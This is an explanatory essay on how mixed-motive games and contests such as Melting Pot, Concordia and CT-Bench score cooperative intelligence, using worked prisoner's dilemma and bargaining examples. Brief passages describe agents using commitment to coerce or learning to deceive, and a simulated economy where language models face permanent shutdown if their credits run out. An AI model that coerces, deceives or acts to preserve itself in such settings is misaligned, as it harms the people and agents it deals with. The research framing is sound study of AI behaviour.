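# Scoring cooperative intelligence in mixed-motive games: mutual gain, social welfare and where the measures fail

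## Mixed-motive games and two worked examples

In a mixed-motive game, the interests of two or more decision-makers partly agree and partly conflict. The buyer and seller of a used car both want the sale to go through, but they disagree about the price. Fishing crews on one lake all want fish there next year, yet each wants a large catch today. Researchers in artificial intelligence use such games to test how well an agent, here a program that chooses its own actions, finds and secures shared gains with others whose goals differ from its own. They usually want a single score so that they can rank agents or run a contest. Such a score is hard to define because the scoring rules that work in simpler games fail in mixed-motive ones.

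### Competition, teams and the ground between them

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It describes a situation by its players, the strategies open to them and their payoffs, which are numbers measuring how good an outcome is for each player. For someone selling a bicycle, the payoff might be the price she gets minus the lowest price she would have taken. Game theorists intend payoffs to cover everything the player cares about, not only money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper to that year's economics prize, notes that if payoffs were only money, a perfectly rational player might give some up out of concern for the other player's income. Many games run for hundreds of steps, and an agent's return is the total payoff it collects in one run.

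In a purely competitive, or zero-sum, game such as chess, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. There is nothing to share, so a player's own return is an obvious score. At the opposite extreme is a team game, in which every player receives the same payoff, as when a group of friends wins or loses a pub quiz together. Team games are also easy to score. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) observe that the only option is to measure the common reward or, equivalently, the team's win rate.

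All games between these extremes are mixed-motive. In a two-player mixed-motive game, the players agree about which outcome is better in at least one pair of outcomes and disagree in at least one other. Most real situations fit this description. Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 prize, made this point in 1960, when game theory still dealt mainly with pure conflict.

In mixed-motive games, neither an agent's own return nor the sum of all players' returns adequately measures cooperative intelligence. An agent can raise its own return by creating something with a partner or by taking something from that partner, and the return alone doesn't distinguish the two. The sum, which one would use to score a team, doesn't show how the players divided the total or which of them produced it.

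### Equilibrium and efficiency

Two ideas from game theory help describe what went right or wrong in a particular run. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, shoppers at supermarket tills are in equilibrium when nobody could get served sooner by switching queues.

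An equilibrium is stable but need not be good for anyone. To judge that, economists check for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Two nurses who each prefer the other's shift can make one by swapping. Once a ward's staff have made every such swap, the rota lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A frontier usually includes many outcomes, and some are very unequal, such as a rota that gives one nurse every weekend off and another none.

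### The dilemma example

Stable outcomes differ most sharply from good ones in a social dilemma, where choices that make sense for each individual leave the whole group worse off. In the everyday case of the lake, each crew does better by catching more, whatever the others do, but if they all do so, the fish disappear. The best-known formal version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. The game with the payoffs below will serve as the *dilemma example*. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

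| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, and since the game is symmetric, the same holds for player 2. Both therefore defect and receive 1 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0, whereas under mutual cooperation either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting.

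Mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement on that equilibrium, since both players move from 1 to 3. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes not on the Pareto frontier. One-sided exploitation is on it because, from the outcome where the payoffs are 5 and 0, any change that helps player 2 lowers player 1's payoff. An agent that left its partner with nothing would therefore pass a test of efficiency alone.

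Du and colleagues set out the conditions that make a two-player game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must yield more for each player than mutual defection (3 against 1), cooperating alone (3 against 0), or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited, which averages 2.5 here. Players must also have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed or fear. Greed is present when defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one (5 against 3), and fear when defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with one (1 against 0). The dilemma example has both. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example with fear alone, in which two countries get 4 each in peace and 2 each in war, while a lone attacker gets 3 and its victim 0. Neither side wants to attack a peaceful neighbour, so peace is an equilibrium, unlike mutual cooperation in the dilemma example.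 War is also an equilibrium, and mutual distrust is enough to bring it about.

If the same two players meet repeatedly and care about their long-run average payoffs, each can threaten to stop cooperating once the other defects. Cooperation in every round then becomes an equilibrium, but so do many other patterns. According to the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games, any feasible pair of average payoffs is an equilibrium outcome as long as each player gets at least the amount to which the other could hold them down. In the dilemma example, that minimum is 1. If player 1 defects in every second round while player 2 always cooperates, their averages are 4 and 1.5. Player 2 has reason to accept this, because mutual defection would pay only 1. A stable arrangement between two agents is therefore not evidence that the arrangement is fair.

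Evaluators mostly use richer versions of the dilemma, in which cooperating takes a long series of actions rather than a single move. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a video-game world called Cleanup, where five agents earn a reward of 1 for every apple they pick. Waste builds up in the water supply and slows the growth of the apples, and beyond a certain level none grow. Somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the water, which earns no reward. Each agent earns more by staying in the orchard as long as others clean, but if nobody cleans, there are eventually no apples to pick. To check that this was a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues took away some agents' ability to clean, trained the rest with a small bonus for group reward, and compared what free riders and cleaners earned as their numbers varied.

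### Coordination games

Some failures to cooperate involve no temptation to defect. In a coordination game, the players do well only if their choices fit together. For example, it hardly matters which side of the road people drive on, as long as everyone picks the same one. Pure coordination is close to a team game. It becomes mixed-motive when the players prefer different ways of coordinating, as with a couple who want to go to a concert together, but one hopes for Bach and the other for Stravinsky. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium, and both people prefer either one to an evening apart. An agent can fail here without being selfish, by expecting the wrong convention.

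### The division example

The couple's choice is a small bargaining problem. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) described the general situation as one in which two people can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. The car sale from the beginning is another example. Many prices would suit both sides, but each side prefers a different one, and if the talks fail, the seller keeps the car and the buyer keeps the money. Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) gives the standard formal version. A bargaining problem consists of a set of payoff pairs the players could reach by agreement and a disagreement point, which is the pair they receive if they do not agree. The set must be closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that any average of two feasible pairs is also feasible.

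The *division example* is a problem of this type. Players 1 and 2 receive payoffs u1 and u2. An agreement is feasible if u1 + 2·u2 is at most 20, u2 is at most 8, and neither payoff is negative. The disagreement point is (0, 0).

The numbers could describe two potters who can rent a studio for 20 hours a week, but only if they sign the lease together. Player 1 gets one unit of payoff from each hour there. Player 2 works more slowly and gets half a unit per hour. She has only enough clay for 16 hours, so her payoff cannot exceed 8. Without a lease, neither makes anything.

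The Pareto frontier is a straight line from (20, 0), where player 1 has the studio to himself, to (4, 8), where player 2 has all the hours she can use and player 1 has the remaining four. Along this line, player 1 loses two units for every unit player 2 gains. Agreements beyond (4, 8), as far as (0, 8), are feasible but wasteful, because they take hours from player 1 that player 2 cannot use. Agreements below the line leave usable hours empty.

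Nearly every feasible agreement leaves both potters better off than no lease, so mutual gains are easy to find but hard to choose among. An even split of the hours gives payoffs of 10 and 5, an even split of payoffs requires uneven hours, and the agreement with the largest total payoff shuts player 2 out. In the dilemma example, by contrast, the cooperative outcome is obvious, but the players have a strong incentive to defect.

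### Who plays whom

A test depends on an agent's co-players as well as on the payoffs, because an agent that meets different partners in effect faces a different problem. Many evaluators now describe these parts of a test with terms from Melting Pot, a suite of test games from DeepMind that later served as the basis of a public contest. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the world from the agents in it. The substrate is the world without its players, meaning the map, the objects, the rules by which they move and the rewards. The focal agents are the ones under test, and the background population is the set of co-players that the evaluator supplies. A scenario is a substrate combined with a particular background population.

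Developers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population, so the focal agents first meet the other players during the test. The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the focal agents, excluding the background players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second edition of the suite, which had grown to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, most of them with mixed incentives.

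Scenarios also differ in who is in the majority. Leibo and colleagues explain why this matters with the example of a self-driving car maker, who cannot know in advance whether the cars will be rare among human drivers or make up most of the traffic. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background players. They must keep the river clean and the apples growing, and the scenario tests whether their cooperation holds up when a few strangers arrive. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority, and the scenario usually tests whether they can pick up the habits of the group they have joined.

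The easiest way to fill the other player positions is with copies of the agent itself, which researchers call self-play. Self-play is a common training method, and as a test it shows what would happen if everyone behaved like this agent, but it is far too lenient a test of cooperation with others. An agent that always drives on the left does perfectly among its copies, as does one that always drives on the right, but the two would collide if they met. Cross-play exposes this problem by testing separately built agents against one another. The political scientist Robert Axelrod did so around 1980, when he ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between programs submitted by different researchers. A Melting Pot scenario also pairs separately built agents, but the evaluator picks one side and keeps it fixed, so every candidate meets the same unfamiliar agents.

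The choice of partners can reverse a ranking. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar co-players than agents trained to maximise their own. This is probably because a population of agents that all maximise the group's reward gets little practice with free riders.

### What a score has to do

Du and colleagues found that researchers agree little on how to measure cooperativeness and use many measures that each fit only one task. Even so, the two examples and the test setting imply some requirements for any general score.

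A measure of cooperative intelligence has to register joint gains. It must distinguish mutual cooperation from mutual defection in the dilemma example, and a shared studio from an empty one in the division example. It must also distinguish a gain that both sides enjoy from a payoff of 5 that one side took from the other. Neither a player's own return nor a check for Pareto efficiency can make that last distinction.

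The score must also credit the right agent. A focal agent that earns 3 per round in the dilemma example may have won over a wary partner, or it may have met one that cooperates with everybody. In Cleanup, a visitor who never cleans the river can still collect plenty of apples if the residents keep it clean. The visitor's return counts only the apples, so it can't be used to tell who did the cleaning.

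The score also has to be comparable across games. Payoffs go up to 5 in the dilemma example and 20 in the division example, while the return in Cleanup is a count of apples over a long run. A plain average would therefore mostly reflect whichever game has the largest numbers. Using the total return of all players does not help because, as Agapiou and colleagues point out, that total is always zero in a zero-sum game, however well the focal agents play.

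## What cooperative intelligence means in these evaluations

The organisers of two public contests, Melting Pot in 2023 and Concordia in 2024, built their scores on a definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which doesn't mention other agents. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and other experts and based this one on what they had in common. They wanted it to fit people, dogs and chess computers alike, so they listed no particular skills, such as memory or language, and treated intelligence as the effect of whatever skills an agent has.

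### From intelligence to cooperative intelligence

A tester can't assume that a program would understand a goal explained in words, so Legg and Hutter use a reward, a number that the environment sends to the agent at every step. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and whoever designs the environment decides what earns it. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if it guesses right. One head is the best guess for fair coins, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

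Their formal measure adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment, and the sum runs over all environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which by assumption never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns rewards in chess and almost nowhere else. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the measure is an ideal that can't be run as a test.

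Legg and Hutter justify the extra weight on simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. The contest organisers kept the wide range of environments but dropped the extra weight on simple ones.

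In *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers' report, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and kinds of co-player. Legg and Hutter's framework can already include co-players, since they are part of the environment from one agent's point of view. Melting Pot separates co-players from the environment.

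The words about social welfare are a bigger change. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed cooperation as a research field within AI, distinguishes two perspectives on any cooperation problem. From the individual perspective, the aim is to help one agent reach its goals among other agents. From the planner perspective, the aim is to raise the welfare of a whole population, often by changing its rules. In traffic, someone with the individual perspective might build a car that is good at changing lanes, while a planner might design a congestion charge. The contest's definition combines the two, because the agent must reach its own goals and the population must benefit.

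### The Melting Pot formula

To turn this definition into a number, the organisers start with the focal per-capita return in a single scenario:

R̄ = (1/m) · Σ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all players. Rᵢ is player i's return, and E[Rᵢ] is its expected value over the randomness in a run. The marker cᵢ is 1 for focal agents and 0 for background players, and m is the number of focal agents.

Cooperative intelligence is the average of this quantity over scenarios:

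CI(F) = ∫ R̄(F(M) | S) dP(S)

F, the entry under test, is a procedure that takes a substrate M and produces a focal population F(M) for it. S is a scenario on that substrate, and P is a probability distribution that weights each scenario. P plays the same role as 2^(−K(μ)) in Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter derived their weights from a general principle, whereas the organisers picked scenarios they considered interesting for research on cooperation. In the final round, the organisers averaged over 51 scenarios that the participants had not seen, spread across four substrates.

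This example shows how much the results depend on P. Suppose the scenarios are long repeated runs of the dilemma example against three partners. One starts by cooperating and then copies the focal agent's last move, another always cooperates, and the third always defects. The table gives long-run average payoffs per round, with the three scenarios weighted equally.

| Focal agent | Against a copier | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector | Score | Partners' average |
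|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Starts by cooperating, then copies | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Tests each partner, then plays whatever pays best | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.33 |

The constant defector and the copier get the same score, although the copier's partners earn three and a half times as much. The copier would score higher than the defector if P gave more weight to partners that copy, and lower if P gave more weight to partners that always cooperate. No choice of weights puts either of them above the agent that tests its partners and cooperates only with those it can't exploit.

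The formula leaves out social welfare, although it is part of the definition. For simplicity, Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of all players' returns. They use it only to decide which behaviour counts as cooperative, and they restricted the contest to scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. The planner's half of the definition therefore affects the score only through the choice of scenarios.

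### Why a high return was supposed to mean cooperation

Leaving welfare out of the formula makes sense if the scenarios themselves force successful agents to cooperate. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In the chosen scenarios, an agent does well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain.
2. An agent's return measures how well it does.
3. Therefore, its return measures how well it cooperates.

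The organisers stated the first premise more strongly in some documents than in others. The report on the 2023 contest requires only that promoting welfare be compatible with success. *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the announcement by the Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity that co-sponsored the event, goes further and tells participants that agents must behave cooperatively to attain a high return, for instance by punishing defectors. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) give the full version in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the report on the 2024 contest. They call a setting "cooperation-eliciting" if an agent performs well there "if (and only if)" it can take advantage of opportunities for mutual gain.

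The weakest wording can't support the argument. The dilemma example satisfies it when the other player always cooperates, because an agent could earn a respectable 3 per round while promoting welfare. But the agent could also earn 5 by defecting. The score needs scenarios in which uncooperative play earns less than cooperation. Either direction of the "if and only if" can fail separately.

The first claim, that an agent does well *if* it takes up opportunities for mutual gain, can fail. Suppose the focal agent is player 2 in the division example, the potter who works slowly, and her partner will sign any lease that leaves him some hours. If she asks for only two of the 20 hours, he gets 18 and she gets 1. Both gain compared with having no studio, and the total of 19 is close to the highest possible, yet she scores only 1. If she insists on 16 hours, the total falls to 12 and her score rises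 to 8. Her return shows that the two reached an agreement, but beyond that it measures her share of it.

The opposite claim, that an agent does well *only if* it takes up such opportunities, fails when a partner keeps giving whatever happens. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the full reward no matter what the agent does, so even doing nothing is optimal. Such an environment is harmless in their measure because it raises every agent's total by the same amount. An over-generous partner does more harm in a contest because an agent gets extra reward for taking advantage of it.

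The claim can also fail when focal agents cooperate only among themselves. Dafoe and colleagues point out that cooperation within a group often harms those outside it, as when bidders at an auction agree to keep the price down. In resident mode, focal agents that shut out a background player are not penalized for it, because the formula gives that player's return a weight of zero. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns.

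An evaluator can protect the premise by choosing partners that respond to how others treat them. For their version of Cleanup, the Melting Pot organisers built a background agent that cleans the river only while other players are cleaning. Free riders can't rely on it to keep the apples growing, so they have a selfish reason to clean too. But the organisers also wanted agents that antisocial co-players can't easily exploit, and testing that required some co-players who offer little to gain.

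The second premise, that return measures doing well, can fail because a result may depend on luck. Legg and Hutter give the example of a man who points at \$10 notes on a table, one after another, and asks "Yes or No?". Whoever says yes gets the note, so after a dozen rounds any sensible person will keep saying yes. But the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive by "dumb luck". On this view, intelligence means choosing what is most likely to work given what one knows, and a single result can't show that. Averaging over many scenarios helps, as long as the same kind of luck doesn't recur in most of them.

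Even if both premises held, the conclusion would be too weak for a contest, which has to rank agents. An "if and only if" claim only separates agents that do well from those that don't. For a higher return to mean better cooperation, each additional opportunity that an agent takes up would have to raise its return, and nothing else could raise it. In the division example, hard bargaining also raises an agent's return.

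### Concordia's version

The Concordia organisers include mutual gain in their definition of cooperative intelligence. Agents in their contest run on a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, and act in text-based worlds. A program called the game master reads what each agent attempts and describes the result. In one world, merchants in a town called Fruitville haggle over prices. In another, workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.

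In Concordia, Smith and colleagues look at whether an agent achieves goals that represent mutual gains, with varied co-players and in varied environments. An agent that takes 5 and leaves its partner with 0 has reached a goal, but it doesn't count because it isn't a mutual gain. The Melting Pot definition allows an agent any goal, but requires it to promote welfare in pursuing that goal. The Concordia organisers sort strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones in advance and score by counting how many players cooperate, so they don't have to compare one player's welfare with another's.

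The new definition still puts few limits on how the parties divide a gain. A merchant's deal with his supplier benefits both of them whether he pays a fair price or the lowest price she would accept.

Smith and colleagues also describe how good cooperation should hold up when strangers arrive. They take the idea from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a habit that is common in a population survives once a few members start to behave differently. They set out three desiderata for an agent's pattern of cooperation:

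- It should resist the spread of non-cooperative strategies.
- It should stay stable whenever that is possible.
- It should change only when the change leads to a better pattern of cooperation.

In the strike substrate, for example, suppose most of the workers are focal agents and are on strike when a newcomer joins. If the newcomer wants to keep working, the focal agents should not follow him back to the factory one by one. If he supports the strike, they should continue striking as before. Resident mode covers both cases. In visitor mode, a single focal agent might join workers who already have their own way of calling a strike, and it should learn theirs instead of insisting on a different one.

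The rule that an agent should change only for the better is consistent with the visitor's case, even though the group's convention may be no better in itself than the one the visitor brought. Whether a pattern is an improvement depends on what the other players are doing, as with which side of the road to drive on, so an agent has to find that out before it can decide whether to adapt.

Concordia's participants knew the scoring method and had practice scenarios, but the final test used new variations and new co-players. Most scenarios offered opportunities to cooperate. In some, the organisers deliberately used co-players with no inclination to cooperate, to see whether agents would adapt when cooperating would gain them nothing. Such cases belong in a good test, since an agent that cooperates with everybody fails the first desideratum. But they do not fit the "if and only if", because an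 agent that does well against such co-players has shown caution rather than skill at finding mutual gains.

### Ability and inclination

The Melting Pot definition describes an ability, but scores record what agents did, and an agent can have an ability without using it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, separates cooperative capabilities (what a system can do) from cooperative propensities (what it tends to do). An agent can fail in a contest because it doesn't know how to reach an agreement or because it doesn't try to, and its return looks the same either way.

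Dafoe and colleagues group the capabilities under four headings and illustrate them with self-driving cars. *Understanding* covers the beliefs and aims of others, as when a car recognises that a pedestrian looking at a phone hasn't seen it. *Communication* lets a waiting car signal that it is about to take a parking space. *Commitment* is the ability to make credible promises. A driver might let another car cut across several lanes only if that car can commit to moving on rather than staying in front. *Institutions* are the rules and customs that make cooperation easier for everyone, such as a well-designed congestion charge.

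All of these also have uses other than cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues note that someone who understands others well can also find their weak points, and that learning to send messages others take as honest is good practice for deceiving them. Trivedi and colleagues make the same point about commitment, which can secure a peaceful agreement but also make a threat credible.

The division example shows both uses. If player 1 can bind himself to a promise, he can offer player 2 an equal split of the hours, for payoffs of 10 and 5, and she can sign without worrying that he will take more later. With the same ability, he could bind himself to reject any lease that gives him fewer than 18 hours. Player 2 would then get 1 if she signs and 0 if she refuses, so she will sign if she cares only about her payoff. His payoff would be 18 instead of 10, so a score that counts only his payoff would rank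 the threat above the promise.

Because of this, the Cooperative AI Foundation aims to support "differential progress", meaning research that advances cooperative abilities more than abilities that also serve deception or coercion. It also acknowledges that researchers have not yet fully defined the skills that make up cooperative intelligence. Dafoe and colleagues suggest two abilities that may favour cooperation. The first is skill at cheap talk, which means exchanging messages that are free to send and bind nobody. This may favour cooperation because listeners can ignore messages they gain nothing from. The second is the ability to make commitments that several parties enter together, as in a contract, rather than commitments that one party imposes on the rest.

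Cooperative skill is unlikely to separate cleanly from coercive skill, since cooperation often depends on some coercion, such as the threat of retaliation in the repeated dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues still expect large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that when everyone gets better at coercion, the advantages tend to cancel out, as when two chess players train equally hard, while gains in cooperation add up. This argument does not carry over easily to a contest, where one side improves and the background population stays the same.

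Unlike ability, an inclination to cooperate can be too strong. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes test items in which an AI system can fail either by refusing to coordinate with a partner or by accommodating the partner too far, for example by taking on the partner's failures or conceding points of substance to preserve the relationship. The right answer is the amount of cooperation that the system's task calls for. Measuring propensities as well as capabilities also improves predictions of how AI systems perform, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

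A reliable record of cooperative behaviour doesn't show why an agent cooperates. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish how much an agent wants to cooperate from whether it has the means, such as a way to communicate or a reputation to protect. They argue that different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. For example, an agent that helps a copy of itself because it cares about the copy should keep helping when their rewards conflict, while one that helps only because they happen to share a goal should stop.

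To tell such motives apart, Perrault and Wilder propose changing one condition at a time. For instance, a researcher could vary whether the partner will find out what the agent decided. An agent that helps only when the partner will know is probably hoping for something in return. They tested this approach on current language models in a simulated economy. A model chooses between packages of tasks that earn credits for itself and for another model. Each model must then pay 10 credits for its upkeep, and any model whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. The models cooperated for substantially different reasons. Their behaviour also changed greatly with the wording of the task and the role it implied, so Perrault and Wilder warn against using results from one setting to predict what a model will do in another.

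## Mutual gain measured against a baseline

To say that both players gained, an evaluator has to set a baseline, which is what each player would have had otherwise. The same result can count as a gain, a loss or neither, depending on the baseline.

### Mutual gain, joint surplus and Pareto improvement

Write uᵢ for player i's payoff and bᵢ for the same player's payoff at the baseline. The player's gain is uᵢ − bᵢ. An outcome is a *mutual gain* if every player's gain is above zero. A *Pareto improvement* on the baseline needs only one gain above zero, as long as none is below. The *joint surplus* is the sum of the gains:

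Σ (uᵢ − bᵢ)

Every mutual gain is a Pareto improvement, and every Pareto improvement has a positive joint surplus, but neither statement holds in reverse. In the division example, the baseline is having no lease, which gives both potters 0. The agreement (20, 0) has a joint surplus of 20, the highest possible, and is a Pareto improvement because player 2 is no worse off. But it isn't a mutual gain, because she gains nothing.

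In the dilemma example, exploitation can earn most of the joint surplus. Take mutual defection as the baseline, so that each player starts from 1 and the total starts from 2. Mutual cooperation brings the total to 6, the most the game allows. To get a score that runs from 0 at mutual defection to 1 at mutual cooperation, divide the joint surplus by its largest possible value:

(u1 + u2 − 2) / (6 − 2)

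When one player defects against a cooperator, the payoffs are 5 and 0, and the score is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. Exploitation therefore scores three quarters as much as full cooperation, even though only the defector gains and the victim's payoff falls from the baseline of 1 to 0.

Another weakness of the joint surplus is that it depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Suppose we double all of player 1's payoffs in the dilemma example. Neither player has any reason to act differently, but mutual defection now totals 3, mutual cooperation 9, and exploitation by player 1 totals 10. Exploitation then scores (10 − 3)/(9 − 3), or about 1.17, which is higher than the score of 1 for mutual cooperation. The test for mutual gain compares each player only with itself, so a change of units can't affect it.

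The test doesn't measure how much each player gains. Averages of 4 and 1.5, which result when one player defects in every second round, pass just as averages of 3 and 3 do. The evaluator must also decide whether to apply the test to rounds, runs or averages over many runs. If two players take turns exploiting each other, no single round is a mutual gain, but each averages 2.5 over the run, which is more than they would get from mutual defection. Averaging over separate runs is riskier, because a partner who lost in one run gets nothing back when a different partner gains in another.

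### Three baselines for one game

Mutual defection is only one possible baseline for the dilemma example. The table adds two others and gives each player's gain in three outcomes.

| Baseline | Both defect (1, 1) | One defects (5, 0) | Both cooperate (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium or guaranteed payoff: 1 each | 0, 0 | +4, −1 | +2, +2 |
| Random play: 2.25 each | −1.25, −1.25 | +2.75, −2.25 | +0.75, +0.75 |
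| Lowest payoff: 0 each | +1, +1 | +5, 0 | +3, +3 |

A player's guaranteed payoff is the most it can secure whatever the other player does. Here it is 1, because defecting never yields less, and this happens to equal the equilibrium payoff. Under random play, each player tosses a coin, so all four outcomes are equally likely and the expected payoff is the average of 3, 0, 5 and 1, which is 2.25.

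Mutual defection is therefore no gain on the first baseline, a loss on the second and a mutual gain on the third. Two agents that never cooperated would pass the test if it used the third baseline. That baseline is the lowest payoff, and no agent can fall below it, so an exploited agent has a gain of 0 instead of a loss, and exploitation counts as a Pareto improvement.

Random play sets too high a baseline in this game. The 2.25 assumes a partner who cooperates half the time, which a player has no reason to expect. In Cleanup, though, random play would probably produce few apples, so the same rule would set a baseline that is easy to beat.

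The most defensible baseline for the dilemma example is the payoff of 1, since either player can get that much without the other's cooperation. By the same reasoning, the natural baseline for a player who can walk away from an interaction is the payoff from walking away. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring the efficiency of road traffic, uses the cost at which a traveller would rather not travel. It lists alternatives including the status quo, a minimum level of service and a reference allocation. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point serves as the baseline.

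### When the equilibrium doesn't settle the question

Many games have several equilibria, so they may have no single "equilibrium payoff" to use as a baseline. For the two countries, both peace (4 each) and war (2 each) are equilibria. Peace is a mutual gain of 2 each if war is the baseline, but no outcome can be a gain if peace is. Repeating the dilemma example makes the choice of baseline even harder, because the folk theorem then allows infinitely many equilibria.

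The guaranteed payoff avoids this problem. A country that attacks is guaranteed at least 2, and in the repeated dilemma the guarantee remains 1. But the guaranteed payoff assumes that the other players do whatever is worst for the agent. If they can always block the agent, its guarantee may be no higher than the lowest payoff, and then almost any result counts as a gain.

An evaluator could instead use the outcome that ordinary self-interested agents would reach as the baseline. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (2026) simulated agents that repeatedly switch to their best response to the others' actions. They tended to reach a better total than in either the worst equilibrium or one picked at random, even when they couldn't see everyone's actions. In games like these, the worst equilibrium is too low a baseline, because even agents with no cooperative skill would appear to have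 gained. However, the simulated agents followed objectives designed to serve a common goal, so the result may not carry over to social dilemmas like the one in the example, where best responses lead straight to mutual defection.

In open-ended games, such as Concordia's text worlds, nobody can list the strategies, let alone find the equilibria, so the evaluator has to get the baseline by running the game. The evaluator could use a population of agents trained only for their own reward, but the baseline then depends on how well they were trained. Where the rules allow it, the payoff from playing alone is a clearer choice. It depends only on the player's own behaviour, and it is easy to see why a player who ends up below it should have refused to take part.

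### Playing alone as the baseline

CT-Bench, a benchmark for agents based on large language models, takes this approach. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues adapted it from Colored Trails, an older research game, in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the goal square. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and nothing otherwise.

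The boards come in three types. On the 20 *independent* boards, each player can finish alone. On the 20 *mutually dependent* boards, neither can. On the 40 *asymmetric* boards, Red can finish alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

A player's baseline is the best score it could reach if the two weren't allowed to interact. The shortest route takes six moves, which leaves 10 of the 16 chips and gives a score of 70. The baseline is 70 for a player who can finish alone and 0 for one who can't. Wyse and colleagues then calculate three measures:

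- **Both Beat Baseline** is 1 if each player scores strictly more than its baseline, and 0 otherwise. This is the test for mutual gain.
- **Normalised joint reward** is the two scores added together and divided by 140, the highest total possible.
- **The Gini coefficient** measures inequality. With two players, it is the difference between their scores divided by twice their sum, so it runs from 0 for equal scores to 0.5 when one player has everything.

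In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves. The next table shows four outcomes on an asymmetric board where Blue needs help with one move.

| What happens | Red | Blue | Normalised joint reward | Gini | Both beat baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Red pays for one of Blue's moves | 65 | 75 | 1.00 | 0.04 | No, Red loses 5 |
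| Each pays for one of the other's moves | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.00 | No, Red gains nothing |
| Red pays for one move, Blue for two | 75 | 65 | 1.00 | 0.04 | Yes |

The last three outcomes all have the maximum joint reward, but only one of them is a mutual gain. Red must end up above 70 to gain anything, which leaves Blue with less than 70, so an equal split can never be a mutual gain on these boards. The Gini coefficient compares final scores and ignores where the players started, so 70 each looks perfectly fair by that measure, although Blue has received the entire surplus.

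Wyse and colleagues tested six language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They told the models to be selfish and to cooperate only when they would strictly benefit. The mean normalised joint reward across all boards was 0.77, yet no model achieved a mutual gain on any asymmetric board. Meta's LLaMA Maverick had the highest joint reward, 0.97, and the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.05, but its rate of mutual gain was also zero. Since asymmetric boards make up half of the test, its joint reward on those boards must have been above 0.9.

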